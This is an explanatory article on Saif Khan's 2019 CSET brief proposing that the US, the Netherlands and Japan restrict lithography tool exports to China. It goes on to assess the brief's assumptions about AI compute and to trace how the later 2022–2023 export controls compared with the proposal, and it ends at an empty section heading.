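# Saif Khan's 2019 CSET brief on export controls and the allied lead in AI chips

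## What did the brief propose?

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* is an eight-page policy brief by Saif M. Khan, published in December 2019 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University where he was a research fellow. Khan argued that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep China dependent on imported chips for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by jointly refusing to sell it the most advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. His CSET biography lists two degrees in physics and a decade as an intellectual property lawyer.

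### How a fab makes an advanced chip

Engineers design a chip by laying out billions of transistors in specialised software, and a factory called a fab builds that layout into a disc of silicon. Some companies do both jobs, while others, such as Nvidia, only design chips and pay a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them.

The fab builds the chip in layers, sometimes dozens. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes the cycle for a single layer. A deposition tool adds a film of material, and the fab coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography tool then shines light through a patterned plate to transfer its pattern to the photoresist, and an etching tool carves the pattern into the film underneath. The fab cleans and flattens the result before starting the next layer. Process control tools check the wafer for errors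 throughout. The industry calls these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). They account for as much as 80% of the cost of building a fab, according to a 2020 Brookings paper by Khan and Carrick Flynn.

Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a "node" and named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a denser and more efficient chip. Moving down one node, such as from 7 nm to 5 nm, roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area. The names correspond only loosely to anything measurable. When a commenter on US export rules complained that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, the Commerce Department agreed and adopted a definition in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal.

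Lithography largely determines how fine the pattern can be. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the business, gives the limit as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the tool can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. A toolmaker that wants finer features therefore needs a higher NA or a shorter wavelength.

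Immersion DUV, which Khan called "ArF immersion", enlarges the aperture by putting a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. It uses deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The best machines reach an aperture of 1.35, whereas older "dry" tools, which send the same light through air, cannot exceed 1. With k1 at its minimum, the smallest feature the best immersion machines can print is about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) instead shortens the wavelength to 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of immersion DUV's.

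Fabs can use immersion DUV to print features much smaller than a single exposure allows by printing one layer in several passes with offset patterns. Khan assigned these tools to the nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm, and EUV to 5 nm and below. In practice, both have been used at 7 nm. Khan (2021) noted in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that TSMC introduced its 7 nm node with immersion DUV and used EUV only for a later version.

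### From AI chips to lithography tools

Khan's argument starts with the cost of AI. Training a leading system such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, could cost tens of millions of dollars even on AI chips, Khan wrote, and orders of magnitude more on less specialised ones. By AI chips he meant three types:

- graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers typically used to train models;
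- field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which they typically used to run finished models;
- application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which served for both.

Khan largely assumed in the brief that access to advanced AI chips matters for a country's standing in AI, and he gave the subject one paragraph. In *AI Chips*, a longer CSET study from April 2020, he and Alexander Mann estimated that using older or general-purpose chips instead costs tens to thousands of times as much.

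Fabs typically made leading AI chips at the 16 nm node and smaller. China's top chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had already reached 14 nm in small volumes, while the world's leaders were preparing for 5 nm. But SMIC depended on imported machines to do this, and Khan wanted the allies to use that dependence.

Khan argued that no country, including the United States, could make leading AI chips with domestic suppliers alone. The supply chain ran through eight sectors, from basic research to distribution, and different countries specialised in different ones. According to figures CSET later sent to the Commerce Department, Taiwan had 92% of the market for logic chips (the kind that do calculations) below 10 nm, and the United States had none. High costs, technical difficulty and economies of scale had reduced the number of companies, especially those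 running chip factories (fabs) or making semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). The United States, the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 90% of the SME market, and six companies held 78%.

| Company | Country | Share of world SME market | Share of its revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18.8% | 30% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6% | 15% |
| Lam Research | United States | 16.8% | 16% |
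| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7% | 18% |
| KLA-Tencor | United States | 6.4% | 16% |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2% | 28% |

These are Khan's figures. The last column covers each company's whole business, which for Nikon includes a good deal besides chip tools.

Lithography was even more concentrated. Only ASML sold EUV tools, at more than $100 million each, and it dominated immersion DUV, where Nikon was the only other supplier. Khan therefore called lithography the primary "choke-point" in China's supply chain, meaning a step that a few suppliers control and the buyer cannot soon replace. Deposition, etching and process control, in which American and Japanese firms led, were secondary choke-points. He took the underlying idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who had coined "weaponized interdependence" for cases where a state uses its authority over the hubs of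 a global network to cut off an adversary.

Khan's final premise was that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years. Much of the proposal depended on this, because the controls would stop working once China could make the equipment itself. He argued that the technology is extremely complex. By his later account, ASML sold its first EUV tool in 2010 and needed another decade to make EUV viable for mass production. China was also short of skilled workers, and Khan thought central planning allocated its resources poorly. The economics of the industry favoured incumbents too, so a newcomer would need massive subsidies even if it found the talent.

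Khan was less confident in the endnotes than in the summary. In one, he identified the real bottleneck as know-how that engineers gain only by doing the work, rather than money, blueprints or machines to take apart, and wrote that it was unclear how long China would need to acquire it with a concerted effort. In another, he listed research that CSET had yet to finish, including a history of how Taiwan and Japan had entered the industry and a count of the talent and funding China could draw on. The main text fairly describes the ten-year estimate as "preliminary analysis", since it was an informed judgement from expert consultation and Khan did not yet have a model or a set of historical cases to back it.

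### The controls Khan described

Khan proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate export controls on EUV and immersion DUV lithography tools bound for China. In an endnote, he wrote that lithography equipment for features of 45 nm and below was already on the US Commerce Control List and on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that agree which goods with both civilian and military uses to control. Exporters have to apply for a licence to sell listed goods abroad, and governments often granted one. Under Khan's proposal, governments would deny most or all applications through "presumptive denial", the policy Washington already applied to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. This is not quite a ban, because an applicant can still make a case for approval, as the Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register.

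Khan's next study of the rules, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), showed that he had been right about EUV but wrong about immersion DUV. The control list's 45 nm limit applies to a figure calculated from the formula above, with k1 fixed at 0.35. For the best immersion tools that figure is 193 × 0.35 / 1.35, or 50 nm, which is above the limit, so they were not controlled. This made the proposal more demanding than it had looked. Stricter licensing would be enough for EUV, but the three governments would first have to write a new control for immersion DUV. Doing that through Wassenaar, whose members include Russia, could be slow and difficult, and Khan later recommended a smaller forum of chip-producing countries.

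Khan suggested that the controls could begin at either the 45 nm or the 65 nm node, and advised against extending them to 90 nm. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese company, was developing a 90 nm lithography tool, so a ban at that level risked pushing Chinese fabs to replace imported tools with a domestic one. It would also bring little security benefit, since AI chips made at 90 nm are much slower and less efficient than leading ones. In 2021 Khan estimated that with a 45 nm threshold, the best chips still available to China would cost about 25 times as much to use as 5 nm chips, compared with five times as much with a 16 nm threshold. But the 45 nm threshold would put at risk $9.6 billion of projected Chinese equipment purchases in 2021, compared with $1.1 billion for 16 nm. By then he regarded 45 nm as the boldest option and thought 28 nm or 16 nm would hold up better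 over time.

The plan required Dutch cooperation. If the Dutch declined, Khan proposed that the United States and Japan instead control certain deposition, etching and process control tools. A fab needs tools for every step of production, so a lithography machine is of little use without the others. Something close to this had already happened at Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that Washington cut off from American exports in 2018. Applied Materials staff left Fujian Jinhua's new $6 billion plant the same day, and engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Khan thought ASML might have withdrawn because its machines had little value there without the American ones. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

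Khan described the fallback's weaknesses in 2021. Many of the other tools are not specific to one node, so it is hard to write a rule that stops advanced production without also stopping older production. They were also the tools China had the best prospects of learning to make, so controls on them might stop working sooner.

### The 90 nm forecast and the caveats

The brief's boldest claim is that, without the allies' equipment, China's chipmaking capacity "would eventually become limited to, at best, the 90 nm node". China was already producing chips at 14 nm, so this would have set it back several generations.

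This forecast depends on the allies withholding immersion DUV tools as well as EUV. Immersion DUV can make chips down to 7 nm, and Khan later wrote that the Dutch refusal to license EUV limited China's fabs to 7 nm. A ban on EUV alone would therefore not push them back past 45 nm. Khan also assumed that China would lose access to advanced deposition, etching and process control equipment, which goes beyond the lithography controls at the centre of the proposal.

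Even then, 90 nm is a pessimistic forecast. Dry lithography tools can serve nodes below 90 nm, and Intel had used them to make 45 nm chips. If ASML and Nikon could still sell dry tools to China, its fabs could have reached at least 65 nm. The forecast therefore fits a ban that starts at 65 nm better than one that starts at 45 nm. Khan's endnote to the sentence supports this reading because it concerns SMEE's 90 nm tool, so he seems to have assumed that China would have only its own lithography machines. He wrote "at best" because there was little evidence that SMEE's tool was reliable or commercially viable at scale.

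The word "eventually" matters too, because an export ban does not remove machines that a fab has already installed. In 2021 Khan expected a much milder outcome than a return to 90 nm. He thought China's advanced capacity would "freeze in place or even shrink", and he called the shrinking the more speculative part. Imported tools could take years to fall into disrepair, and Chinese fabs were stockpiling them. Capacity would shrink only if the allies also withheld the technical data that foreign firms need to offer repairs.

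The brief does not actually recommend the controls. Khan wrote that they "could" preserve the allied lead and keep China dependent for the "near- to mid-range", and that their effects would be complex, both good and bad. He named three risks:

- Equipment makers would lose revenue, at least in the short run. The losses would reach beyond ASML and Nikon, since a fab that cannot buy lithography tools has no use for the American and Japanese machines that work alongside them. Applied Materials, with 30% of its revenue from China, had the most exposure of the six companies.
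- Some firms might consider moving operations to countries without controls, as had happened after the United States restricted exports of satellites.
- China might retaliate, in ways that Khan did not specify.

Khan did not estimate the size of these drawbacks or weigh them against the benefits, leaving that work to a future CSET report. The fuller assessment, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, came out in January 2021. In it, Khan wrote that the United States and its allies should control both kinds of lithography tool and presumptively deny export licences for them.

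## Does a lead in chips give a lead in AI?

Khan proposed export controls on chipmaking machines to preserve an allied lead in AI. Khan linked the two by assuming that older chips cannot do the work of new ones, that a country short of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) will fall behind in AI, and that depending on foreign chips makes a country vulnerable to pressure. The evidence since 2019 supports some of these assumptions better than others.

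### Can older chips do the same work?

Khan pointed to the difficulty of running systems such as AlphaZero as well as the cost of training them. Less advanced chips could run a trained model orders of magnitude more slowly, which would rule them out for critical systems that must respond in real time.

Four months later, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) split the cost advantage into two parts. Over a typical three-year life, chips made at 16 nm or below were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with older technology. For training, specialised design multiplied cost-effectiveness by a further 10 to 1,000 compared with general-purpose processors. Multiplying the two gives Khan's overall figure of 100 to 10,000 times.

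Lithography controls affect only manufacturing, so a Chinese company that loses access to advanced fabs can still design specialised chips. Its cost penalty is therefore closer to 10 times than to 10,000. In 2019 that would have turned a training run costing tens of millions of dollars into one costing hundreds of millions, which a determined government could have paid.

Most of the extra cost of using older chips comes from running them, because their larger transistors use far more electricity. In their longer study for CSET, Khan and Mann estimated that a finished silicon wafer cost about $17,000 at 5 nm and $9,300 at 7 nm. But the 5 nm wafer held more chips of equal complexity, so the cost per chip was about the same, at $238 for 5 nm and $233 for 7 nm. Khan and Mann concluded that developing cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips was "virtually impossible", although their figures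 better support the conclusion that it would be very expensive.

The assumption has become stronger as AI budgets have grown. Brookings reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. At that scale, even a fivefold cost penalty is very hard to afford. China has plenty of energy, which eases the problem Khan and Mann described, but its more pressing problem in 2026 is getting enough advanced chips.

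### Does a shortage of compute hold a country's AI back?

The best-known counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In May 2024 it released a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its later reasoning model, R1, surprised investors so much that the Nasdaq fell 3.1% in a day. Both models seemed to show that clever engineering could make up for a lack of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design, so control over computing power counts for less.

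However, DeepSeek did use advanced chips to build these models. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, DeepSeek reportedly trained the May 2024 model on Nvidia A100s stockpiled before the US controls of October 2022. It trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, which Washington did not restrict until October 2023. These models are therefore good evidence that a lab can do a lot with a limited supply of advanced chips, but they provide little evidence that it could manage with inferior ones.

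Efficiency gains also help whoever has more compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that algorithmic ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, so neither side keeps a large advantage in them for long. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, which limits how far talent can replace it. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that favours stricter controls, has cited the remark as evidence that controls work.

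By late 2026, most estimates put Chinese models roughly half a year or more behind American ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated a lead of about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Later that month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave nine months as the upper end.

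Other assessments make the gap look smaller. In April, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a Stanford finding that China had almost caught up in chatbot performance. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country. These assessments are compatible with a lag of several months, because a model can score close to the leaders on a test they passed half a year earlier.

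The gap in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia run by Huawei, the telecoms company that is now also China's biggest developer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images, and used the count to estimate how much power the site could use and then how many of Huawei's Ascend chips it could hold.

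Cottier and Bye estimated that the operational buildings at Horinger had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

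Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China in total, which a comparison of single sites cannot show. The gap in chip production is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, cited IFP estimates that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much as the United States in 2026. If these figures are roughly right, a good part of China's existing compute must come from foreign chips.

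China is several times behind in compute but only months behind in its best models. This suggests that a shortage of compute slows a country down but doesn't stop it from competing. The evidence is imperfect, though, because Chinese companies have had other help. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three sources: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The US government and American labs acted against all three in November 2026. If the lag in models now grows, the shortage matters more than the earlier figures suggested.

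#### Training a model and serving it

A shortage of compute affects training and serving differently. To train a leading model, a developer needs a very large number of chips working together on one job, often for weeks. Serving means running the finished model for users, and a company can divide that work among many smaller groups of chips. Weaker chips are therefore easier to use for serving, although a popular service may need a great many of them.

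DeepSeek now serves one of its models, V4.1 Flash, partly on Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for a response to begin. DeepSeek had stored and reused the results for most of the text, which greatly reduced the work. The sample shows that Huawei's chips can run a commercial service well, but it is not evidence about training.

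Serving models on domestic chips can still help with training indirectly. Zhong Xinlong, an AI researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, made this point in *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. A finished model changes little, so engineers can tune it closely to one kind of chip. Companies that move serving to Chinese chips can then save their best foreign ones for developing the next model.

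Chinese companies can also train on domestic chips, but Epoch AI expected them to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is accurate, large-scale training on domestic chips is already possible.

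Compute matters for running models as well as training them, because it limits how many people and businesses can use a country's AI. Somala's *Ban the H20* criticised US controls for focusing on training hardware while letting China buy chips well suited to running models. Khan's 2019 argument covered both uses.

### Does dependence give leverage?

Khan cited two theories of dependence in an endnote. In "The Logic(s) of Strategic Assets", Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding described three conditions that make a country vulnerable through an import. A few foreign suppliers must dominate the market, so that they could cut the country off. Supply and demand must both respond weakly to price, which means other producers cannot quickly make more and buyers cannot easily use less. The country must also need a steady flow of the good, because otherwise it could escape the threat with one large purchase.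 Khan called AI chips an "archetypal" case. Stockpiles like DeepSeek's can delay the effect of a cutoff, but they lose value as better chips come out.

In Farrell and Newman's account of "weaponized interdependence," a government can exploit such a weakness if it has legal authority over the hubs of an international network. Companies build these networks for efficiency, and the networks come to rely on a few hubs. For lithography, that authority belongs mainly to the Dutch government.

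In both theories, a supplier can gain leverage by threatening to cut off sales. Carrying out the threat uses up much of that leverage, because the buyer then has a strong reason to find a substitute and the supplier can offer only to resume sales. Khan's plan withheld only chipmaking machines, so the allies could still threaten to stop selling chips. In 2021 Khan still recommended "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence". Washington moved to a policy of denial in October 2022, when it restricted chips as well. Denial limits what China can do with AI now, but it leaves Washington with fewer sales that it can threaten to stop.

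#### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

Supporters of chip sales have since taken up the dependence argument. Their first major dispute with supporters of denial concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet US export rules. After Washington effectively banned H20 sales to China in 2025, the American technology think tank ITIF (2025) argued that the ban would speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. It also pointed to Nvidia's $5.5 billion loss and warned that American companies need global sales to pay for research. IFP opposed H20 sales, noting that three Chinese firms had ordered more than $16 billion worth of the chips, enough to more than double China's stock.

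Khan later sided with denying China powerful chips. He joined IFP after serving in the White House and the Commerce Department, and published papers there in October and December 2025 on whether to sell China more powerful Nvidia chips. The October paper examined the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship at half the price, so a buyer could get roughly the same capability by purchasing twice as many. Khan calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, and warned that selling it would depart from a strategy of denying rivals powerful compute. His position had changed since the 2019 brief, which included continued chip imports in its plan.

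The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the United States reopened a route for sales of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in January 2026. CFR estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* presents a compromise in which the United States would sell some chips but limit the quantity to protect its relative advantage. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

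The case for selling American chips to China depends partly on whether sales would persuade it to put less effort into its own chips, and there is little sign that they would. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese officials told AI labs to run their models on domestic chips but were considering allowing H200s for advanced research. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but Beijing had not yet approved the imports. China was already investing heavily in its own chip industry by 2020, before the chip controls, so they cannot have started that effort, although they may have strengthened it.

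The argument about lost revenue is weaker when chips are scarce. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, argued that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies, because manufacturers cannot expand production fast enough. If so, Nvidia could sell many of those chips elsewhere. The US government has still not settled on a strategy. In December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, described a choice between trading controls for concessions and enforcing them strictly. They thought a middle path was more likely than either.

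Smuggling weakens both strategies. A threat to stop sales is weaker if the buyer has another source, and a ban is less effective if chips get through anyway. Chatham House cited reports of widespread smuggling and alleged grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore. Renting chips abroad creates a separate gap because the hardware never enters China, and members of Congress have shown growing interest in restricting such rentals. Khan's focus on lithography has an advantage against smuggling, because a lithography machine is enormous and its owner needs the manufacturer's help to keep it running, while chips are small and easy to resell.

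### Could controls speed up a race?

Khan assumed that the United States and China were rivals and warned that China might retaliate, but did not ask whether controls could push both countries to develop AI faster and with less care. A country that fears losing access to chips may invest more urgently in its own, while companies in the leading country may treat a narrow lead as a reason not to slow down. Sullivan, who supported keeping the lead, cautioned against sacrificing safety to do so.

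Some analysts question whether "race" is the right description. Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed this in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* in June 2026. Brookings has also argued that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption than about a single contest to build artificial general intelligence. If so, a policy designed to win that contest may be based on a misjudgment of China's goals.

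Supporters of controls reply that a longer lead makes caution easier. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that extending the American lead would allow more time to manage risks and would strengthen the US position in international negotiations. The underlying report, IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, pairs this with research on verification, so that countries that distrust each other could check compliance with an agreement. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* adds that a country considering a slowdown must also get China to show restraint.

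This reply works only if the leading country uses its extra time for safety. Export controls do not require that, and American companies also compete with one another. The supporters' case is therefore stronger when they combine controls with domestic rules and an offer to negotiate, neither of which Khan discussed in the brief.

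## How much of the proposal became policy, and was the brief the cause?

Export controls now cover much of the chipmaking equipment that Khan wanted the allies to withhold from China. Governments imposed the controls in a different order from the one he proposed and set the limit at a more advanced node. The United States also restricted sales of AI chips, although Khan had wanted those sales to continue. The brief's influence is hard to isolate because Khan kept developing the idea in later papers and then worked in government.

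### From an option to a recommendation

In the brief, Khan described controls that the allies "could" apply. Four months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) wrote that the allies "can and should" apply them. Their top priority was controlling lithography equipment able to make chips at 45 nm and below. They also noted that the existing control list did not cover the better immersion DUV machines, and asked governments to add them.

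Khan and Flynn estimated how much the controls would reduce Chinese companies' share of the world's fab capacity. Measured by the number of silicon wafers processed each month, their share would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%. Measured by the number of transistors on those wafers, which gives more weight to advanced chips, it would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

These figures assume that the controls succeed completely. Khan and Flynn calculated what would be left if China lost all its capacity at 45 nm and below. They therefore assumed that Chinese fabs could not keep their imported machines running once the makers stopped repairing them. The estimate leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China. If those are counted and the controls spare them, the quality-adjusted share of fabs located in China falls only from 6.1% to 3.3%.

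The two also answered the brief's warning about lost revenue. They argued that world demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are, so fabs in other countries would eventually buy the machines that China could not. They quoted Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said the company would ship to other customers. But Wennink was talking about EUV tools, which ASML had never delivered to China. ASML had an established business selling immersion DUV tools there, and losing it would cost more.

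In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January 2021, Khan widened the list of targets to include photoresists, photomasks (the patterned plates used in lithography), and some chip design software. He argued that countries should act together, because broad controls by the US alone could send its chip industry into decline. He wanted restrictions on finished chips to come only after the equipment controls had worked, and to target uses such as weapons and surveillance while allowing ordinary commercial sales.

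Two of Khan's suggestions from 2021 look much like what the US government later did. He suggested refusing deposition and etching tools to any Chinese fab that makes chips at 16 nm or below, while still licensing the tools to less advanced fabs. He also thought the United States could win cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan by restricting its own equipment exports as well as asking them to restrict theirs.

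### The National Security Commission on AI

In March 2021 the proposal gained official backing from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress had created in 2018. NSCAI recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively deny licences for advanced chipmaking equipment bound for China. Its *Blueprint for Action* names both EUV and immersion DUV and sets the threshold at 16 nm and below. Van Gerven pointed out in the Dutch trade press, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, that only EUV tools faced restrictions at the time, so the recommendation would block more of ASML's exports.

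The commission drew on Khan's 2021 paper, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, rather than the 2019 brief. Two of the commission's endnotes cite the paper, and none cites the brief. Khan had recommended controls on the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers that go into EUV machines, and the commission listed the same three components in the same order. The commission's fallback, joint controls with Japan and the United Kingdom on atomic layer etching tools, also comes from Khan's paper.

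The commission was cautious about restricting finished chips, warning that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors could substantially harm American companies. It wanted sellers of high-end AI chips to certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses, and to report their sales to China every quarter. Its broader goal was for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

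### The October 2022 controls

The Biden administration went further on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out new rules for advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes four connected restrictions:

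- **AI chips.** Sellers needed a licence to export chips that combined very high processing power with very fast connections to other chips, and Washington presumed that it would refuse. The limit caught chips built for data centres but spared those in games consoles.
- **Chip design.** Chinese companies could no longer have such chips made abroad. The United States did this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology.
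- **Chipmaking equipment.** Fabs in China lost access to American tools for making advanced chips.
- **Parts for equipment.** Chinese toolmakers lost access to American components that they could use to build machines of their own.

For logic chips, the equipment threshold was the 16/14 nm node. The rules also covered DRAM, a type of short-term memory, at 18 nm and below, and flash storage chips with 128 or more layers. A Chinese fab already making chips this advanced faced a broader ban. SMIC was making chips at 14 nm, so its production line lost access even to older American tools. The bureau was more lenient with foreign companies' fabs in China, considering their applications case by case. Khan had suggested a similar exemption in 2021.

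This first round of controls mostly left out lithography. According to DLA Piper (2022), the rules created a new control-list entry for certain chipmaking tools, which took effect the same day. That entry covered deposition equipment. Immersion DUV machines stayed off the control list, and the US government could restrict ASML only indirectly, for instance by barring American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese fabs. ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

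The first round of controls resembled the brief's fallback more than its main proposal, except that Khan had expected Japan to join from the start. Instead, the United States acted alone, which he had warned against in 2021.

In October 2023, Washington closed some of the gaps in the 2022 controls by extending them to a much larger set of chips and tools. According to CSIS (2025), Nvidia had kept selling China slightly weaker chips that, in the Commerce Department's view, were nearly as good for training AI models. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes how the bureau moved the 2022 equipment entry into the main control-list categories for chipmaking tools and added further types of machine.

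The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added immersion DUV tools, among other items, to the control list. It changed the formula that had kept these tools off the list, lowering the factor k1 from 0.35 to 0.25, which brings the best immersion machines under the 45 nm limit. The bureau also added a test of how accurately a machine lines up one pattern with the next, since a fab needs that accuracy to print a layer in several passes. Further updates followed in December 2024 and January 2025.

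### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023, after months of American pressure. The three governments did not publish the agreement, and each ally then wrote its own rules.

From July 2023, Japan required exporters to get a licence to send 23 types of chipmaking equipment to most countries, including China. Dutch rules followed in September 2023 and covered ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, and some deposition tools. Neither government named China as the target.

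The Dutch rules at first left out two slightly older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In its October 2023 rule update, the United States claimed authority over exports of both to advanced Chinese fabs, even though ASML builds them in the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licenses for both models, so that ASML would apply to it rather than to the US government.

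| | Khan's 2019 brief | US controls, October 2022 | Dutch and Japanese rules, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tools | EUV and immersion DUV | Deposition tools, plus a wider range for advanced fabs | Newer immersion DUV, plus deposition, etching and other tools |
| Threshold | 45 nm or 65 nm | 16/14 nm for logic chips | Mostly each machine's performance |
| Who acts | Three countries together | The United States alone | Each country under its own law |
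| Licensing | Presumptive denial | Presumptive denial, with exceptions for foreign-owned fabs | Case by case |
| Finished AI chips | China keeps importing them | Restricts the most powerful | Not included |

By late 2023 the three countries Khan had named were all restricting exports of immersion DUV machines, but much more narrowly than he had proposed. His 45 nm threshold with presumptive denial would have stopped nearly every sale of these machines to Chinese fabs, while the 2023 rules let ASML keep selling many of them to fabs that made older chips.

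### What did the brief contribute?

The match between the brief and the later rules is weak evidence of influence. So few companies sold advanced lithography tools that anyone looking for a way to restrict Chinese chipmaking was likely to think of controlling those tools. Where the rules differ from the brief, they often follow Khan's later work. For example, the 16 nm threshold and the idea of judging a tool by the fab it is going to were both among the options he preferred in 2021.

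The brief's influence is easier to trace through citations. Khan and Flynn cited it in three endnotes, for the choice of lithography tools, the policy of presumptive denial and the toolmakers' exposure to China. Khan's 2021 paper developed the same proposal, and the commission cited that paper. The brief was thus an early draft of an argument that the commission used in a later, more detailed version.

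Khan's career is the strongest evidence that his ideas reached the people writing the rules. His staff page, IFP's *Saif Khan*, lists him as a former Director for Technology and National Security at the White House National Security Council, where he worked on semiconductors and AI. A biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, confirms the White House post. Khan later advised the Secretary of Commerce as Counselor for Critical and Emerging Technologies and coordinated the Secretary's AI policy work. He was also a senior adviser to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

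Neither biography gives dates for these jobs or names the rules he worked on. The biographies show that Khan was in a position to influence chip policy, but not that he drafted the October 2022 controls or persuaded anyone to adopt them.

Like Khan, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra moved from CSET into government. Matheny, CSET's founding director, served on the National Security Commission on AI and then took a senior technology post in the White House in 2021. Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, ran the National Security Council's technology directorate. Their presence makes it more likely that officials knew CSET's research on chips, but it also makes the effect of one eight-page brief harder to separate from everything else these people knew and had written.

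Officials explained the change in other terms. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He argued that this was no longer enough and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in areas such as advanced chips. He did not credit a think tank, but officials seldom do in such speeches, so the omission is weak evidence about what his staff had read.

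#### Causes that owe nothing to the brief

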